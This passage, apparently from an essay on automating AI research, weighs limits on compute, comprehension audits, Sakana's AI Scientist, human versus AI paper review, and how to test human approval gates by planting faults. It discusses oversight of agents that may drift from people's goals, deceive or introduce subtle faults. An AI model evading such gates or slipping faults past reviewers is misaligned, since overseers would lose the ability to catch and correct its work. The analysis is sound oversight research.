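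A cap on computing power would limit how many experiments agents can run, and so how much work people have to oversee. It would become less effective as agents learned to get more from each experiment. Regulators would also have to decide which experiments are about capabilities and which are about safety, and an experiment on making a model follow instructions better could be both.

Neither limit depends on whether people understand the work. Comprehension audits could add that condition by letting research advance only as fast as someone could explain it. Audits would address the loss of understanding more directly, but a company could fake them more easily than it could fake compliance with a limit on computing power, which outsiders can measure.

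A company that adopts such limits alone may lose its lead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company will accept evaluators who work inside it, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If so, Anthropic could continue at the same speed even if evaluators found that people no longer understood the research.

### The case for full automation

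All these proposals assume that people add enough to justify the delay. Some researchers doubt this, and they have reasonable evidence. Anthropic's engineers missed bugs that an AI reviewer would have caught, and by August 2026 human researchers' ideas no longer measurably improved the work of the company's agents. An approval step can also do more harm than good if everyone else is less careful because they assume the approver has checked.

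*The AI Scientist*, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, was an early attempt to automate the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system proposes ideas, discards those too similar to published work, writes and runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. A version of the study appeared in *Nature*.

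The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33, above the average needed for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising ideas and results at each stage, but did not change the papers. Later agents are much more capable, as the experiments from August 2026 show.

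The system's automated reviewer allows a more direct comparison between human and AI gates. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to a conference in 2025 and compared its results with those of a 2021 experiment in which two groups of human reviewers judged the same papers.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on accepted and rejected papers | 66% | 66% |
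| Rejected a paper that the conference had accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted a paper that the conference had rejected | 17% | 52% |

A second group of experts turned down about half of the papers that the first had accepted, which supports the sceptics and shows that a single human judgement of research is unreliable. The human and AI reviewers had equal averages but tended to make opposite errors. The AI reviewer accepted about three times as large a share of the rejected papers as the human experts did, which is the more serious error for a company that wants review to keep bad work out. The two tests used different conferences and years, so the comparison is rough, and a newer model might do better.

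Advocates of full automation can also argue that waiting for humans makes AI less safe. If agents can find fixes for deception in days, waiting weeks for approval keeps the faulty models in use longer. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* replies that without guidance, small departures from what people want can build up over long periods, so a slower process might still produce better research. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens. A reader of the agenda asked why people would need special tools to guide agents that had good judgement and were faithful to their goals. The author conceded that the argument for guidance is weaker for such agents, but doubted that anyone could yet tell when agents had reached that point.

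According to Bodkin and colleagues, the Sakana team and Recursive, a startup that openly pursues recursive self-improvement, both acknowledge that making such self-improvement safe is an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore keep people in charge until developers can present a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

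### What would justify removing a human gate

The value of an approval step depends on the faults that people catch and automatic checks miss. Suppose one change in 200 has a serious fault that the automatic checks miss, and reviewers catch 10% of these, or one fault in every 2,000 changes. If each review takes half an hour and costs the company $150 an hour, the company spends $150,000 for each fault caught. That is far too much if a typical fault wastes an afternoon of computing, but well worth it if a typical fault would damage the company's next model. The company could reasonably remove the approval step for changes where the likely damage is small and keep it for changes that could damage the next model.

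A company could measure how much human reviewers add by planting 300 serious faults among ordinary changes. If its automatic checks catch 270, the other 30 would go to reviewers, mixed with sound changes. If the reviewers catch 15 of them, human review halves the number of faults that get through, and removing it would be hard to defend. If the reviewers catch none, that is evidence for removing it, but 30 faults are too few to be sure, because reviewers who would catch 10% of such faults would still miss all 30 about 4% of the time.

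The reviewers also need enough time. If they had only 4.5 seconds per line, as in the earlier example, a poor result would show that the company had overloaded them, not that people can't help. Comparing rushed reviewers with unhurried ones would show whether the company should remove the gate or send fewer changes through it.

Planted faults can include only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of, so the company would also need evidence from real work, such as close reviews of a random sample of the changes that agents approved. It could collect this evidence before removing the gate by letting agents make a provisional decision on each change while people still make the final one. The reviewers should not see the agents' decision first, because they may just agree with it.

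Good results would justify removing the gate only for the tasks and models that the company tested. A new model may make different mistakes, so the company would have to repeat the tests when it switched models. It would also have to be able to put the gate back. If its engineers have not read any training code for two years when a new model starts to introduce subtle faults, putting the gate back will not make them able to find those faults.
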